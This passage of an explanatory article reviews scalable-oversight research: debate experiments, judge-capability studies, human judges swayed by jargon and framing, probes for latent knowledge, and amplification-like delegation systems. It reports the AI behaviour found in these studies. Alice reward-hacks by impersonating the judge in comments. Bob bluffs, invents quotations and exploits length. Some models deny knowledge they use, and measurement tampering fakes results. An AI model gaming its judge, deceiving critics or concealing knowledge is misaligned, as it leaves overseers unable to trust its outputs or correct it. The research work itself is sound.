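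| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy later in training |
|---|---|---|
| A judge who saw only her solution | 72.6% | Fell |
| A judge who also saw Bob's criticism | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| The true answer | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between judging Alice alone and rewarding true answers, but that gap was under five percentage points. Accuracy also did not collapse, which matters more because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on a task with no answer key, so they don't know when to stop training.

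Without Bob, Alice learned to impersonate the judge or an imaginary critic in comments within her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

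Slower training could explain some of the delay in reward hacking. To keep the two players stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training is a less natural explanation for the higher peak.

Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The main results depended on limiting his criticisms to 50 to 150 words, which could also prevent him from explaining a subtle error.

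Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, defend letting Bob lie. They argue that developers will use only Alice's first answer, so Bob's honesty doesn't matter as long as he makes her answers better. They nevertheless found his use of capital letters and his talk of catastrophic flaws discouraging. Alice and Bob are also the same model, so training that rewards Bob for bluffing could affect how the model behaves elsewhere, which the experiment did not test.

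### Weaker judges, misleading prompts and untrained critics

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked this judge faster when there was no debate. Bob's criticism helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped further, bringing accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The transcripts were still poor, as Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

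In another test, Alice was instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's peak accuracy was roughly the same as before, because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. This is encouraging but weak evidence about misaligned models, since a single instruction is easier to train away than a learned goal.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob could learn to tell the judge the truth. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when trained on the correct answers, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspected that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. Debate's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but in this experiment a critic capable of recognising the truth still struggled to convince the judge of it.

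It is unclear whether the critic has to be trained. In early trials at DeepMind, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, reached a different conclusion in 2026 by sampling many responses instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, about 52,500 responses at a cost of roughly $500. The researchers then selected the solutions that did best with the judge, a step that imitates some of the pressure of training.

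On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the unaided judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most damaging criticisms, the kind a trained critic would learn to write, brought no clear further gain. If that holds generally, an ordinary model told to criticise might provide most of debate's benefit without any contest.

Arcadia's main experiments used only 28 questions, too few to detect small gains from better critics. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't reveal a trick that training would reinforce across thousands of questions, such as impersonating the judge. DeepMind's results are stronger evidence on whether critics need training, though its comparison was also preliminary.

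In the 2018 theory, a debate narrows a large argument, round by round, to one small claim. None of these experiments came close to that. The longest debate had four turns, and the judge saw the whole solution. The experiments tested whether an opponent makes a judge harder to fool, but not whether a judge can supervise an argument too long to read. Guan and Hou did train models to break claims into parts, but those models barely learned.

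### How capable the judge has to be

Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research worked with Goyal to study when a critic helps a weak judge. They paired strong models with weaker judges and compared debate with consultancy. In their version of consultancy, the proposer chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. Their debates were less adversarial than DeepMind's because the critic could agree with the proposer.

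They scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table combines the original logic and code tasks with mathematics results from a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

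| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
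| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of ability, which varies with the task. Judges below the threshold summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it, and made arithmetic mistakes when they did check. The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or it has nothing to contribute. On code, the two weaker pairs met neither condition, so the experiment can't show which condition mattered more.

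The measured benefit of debate also depends on what it is compared with. On mathematics, gpt-oss did better with debate than with a one-sided defence, but no better than when the judge saw the solution alone, because the defence had persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers. In the three pairs where debate helped on logic and code, it cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points without making them reject many more correct ones. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because a model trained with a judge that accepts wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

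Even the better judges seem to have deferred heavily to the critic. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Replies after the critic's opening statement added nothing. One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate studies, said the method sounded more like a grader with extra help than like debate, since nobody had to argue the other side. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favoured debate. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting plain accuracy, which still rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five pairings where they considered debate successful.

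*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that the judge's ability matters. Judges' performance in debates rose with their general ability, while the debaters' performance hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues note that debate did better than the study's other oversight methods at a given gap in ability, but that every method became less reliable as the gap widened.

### Human judges and Barnes's standard

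Human judgment still matters if people set the rules and check the results of such training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

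Human judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% when the final question concerned a different aspect of the same topic, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did.

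Judge hacking also works on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a framing that it introduced early and kept returning to. Among 369 participants, these tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. There was too little data to show that any single tactic worked by itself.

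The team had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one model judge, so a random piece of jargon would probably have less effect. But nobody had trained the debaters to exploit human judges, and such training could produce much more effective tactics. Using several judges might help, especially if they make different mistakes. In the study by Carro and colleagues, weighted votes among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but panels of model judges did not improve significantly. When the panel's members were all alike, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

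In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Barnes, who had called in 2025 for very reliable verdicts from well-trained judges, argued that showing a statistically significant improvement usually takes many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires roughly 390 judgments in each condition. Thirty careful debates could be more useful. If judges got all 30 right, the method would very likely be more than 90% reliable, because a method that was right exactly 90% of the time would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time.

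By that standard, 57.6% is a failure, though a significant improvement. Each participant in these studies read one short debate and couldn't question the debaters, so the results are weak evidence of what a trained judge could do in an hour. Barnes's design would also be better at detecting obfuscated arguments, which take time to construct and are unlikely to appear in three turns of 100 words.

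### Looking for knowledge inside a model

Work on latent knowledge began with the simplest form of the problem, which is to find out whether a model represents a statement as true without relying on what it says. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The probe gives the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

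(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalises a probe for giving both statements a probability of 0.5. This term is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. No one has to label any statement as true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

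This method tests one of ARC's ideas, that consistency might single out an honest reporter. But consistency doesn't rule out the human simulator, because a probe that tracked what most people believe, or the opinions of a character in the text, would also give opposite answers to opposite statements. The researchers could check that the probe had found something close to truth because the questions had known answers, but nobody could check this in the cases ARC worried about.

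Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe trained on easy cases still identifies the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, they trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts without the name and applied them to prompts with it. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the new questions were also harder. A reporter for the vault would have to generalise in the same way, from thefts that people can see to thefts they can't. But these models had learned the right answers and then a simple rule for when to give wrong ones, which may make the right answers unusually easy to recover.

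*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) came closest to the vault example. It introduced four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened, but tampering can make all of them give the same false result. A detector learns from cases where the measurements are known to be reliable, then has to tell real successes from faked ones in other cases. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection. The datasets test whether a model's internals distinguish the equivalent of a real diamond from a faked camera feed, when the researchers know which is which.

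Later work studied how to elicit knowledge that people lack or that models deny having. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm in which a model labels its own training examples, favouring labels that are consistent with one another. On one task that models do far better than people, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, and the algorithm brought out more of the model's ability than prompting it with their labels did. This is direct evidence that a model can be trained without being limited by its overseers' mistakes.

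The same study includes a case designed to fail. The researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, and the algorithm had no way to discover this because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The algorithm brings out concepts that are already prominent in the model. If those concepts don't match the question people want answered, the algorithm may return a consistent answer to a different question.

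Cywiński (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that use a fact but deny knowing it. One had learned to write as if the user were a woman, while denying that it knew the user's gender. Another model, the auditor, tried to discover the secret. The most effective approach was to write the beginning of the secretive model's reply and let the model continue. Tools that read the model's internals also helped, but less. This tests whether researchers can overcome concealment, a narrower problem than ELK because people could easily understand and state the secrets.

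Methods that examine a model's internals are worth using only if they reveal more than its answers do. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tests this with a task in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid. The model must judge whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are the correct endpoints of other paths, so a position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between answers, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the study found essentially no hidden knowledge.

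The study also challenges earlier claims about probes. When models wrote their answers freely, as in much of the earlier work, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes. Probes may therefore have detected visible features of the answer, such as its length or wording, rather than knowledge the model was withholding.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to use latent knowledge without a probe. During training, the model faces evaluators ranging from poor to good, and developers tell it how reliable the current one is. At deployment, they tell it that the evaluator is ideal and hope it will act on everything it knows. ARC's counterexample applies here too, because a model could learn to satisfy the best evaluator it met in training and do no more than that when deployed.

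In all of these experiments, researchers look for facts that people already have words for, such as whether a program works or where an ant ends up. The experiments do not test ontology identification, which is the matching of a model's concepts to people's. Testing it would require a model with concepts that people lack and an independent way to learn what those concepts mean.

### Relatives of amplification

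Amplification has had much less attention. No recent experiment appears to run the full loop with people, or on a task that people can't check. The study by Shin and colleagues comes closest, but it used tasks with known answers.

Systems that split up work have become common. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model treats a long prompt as data in a programming environment and can call further copies of a model to handle parts of it. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on filtered examples of a 480-billion-parameter model working this way, and it improved substantially. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) extended this approach to a 27-billion-parameter model, using training examples produced with a teacher's hints. After training, the model scored 12.4 points higher on average, delegated more often and used a third as many turns in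 its main line of work.

These systems resemble H consulting copies of X, and they show that models can now find useful subquestions, which GPT-2 rarely could in 2019. But they learn to delegate more, whereas distillation would teach X to answer without delegating. Training a model on conclusions it reached through long reasoning is closer to distillation. But when the reward comes from answers that a program can check, this training doesn't use the human judgment that amplification was meant to extend.
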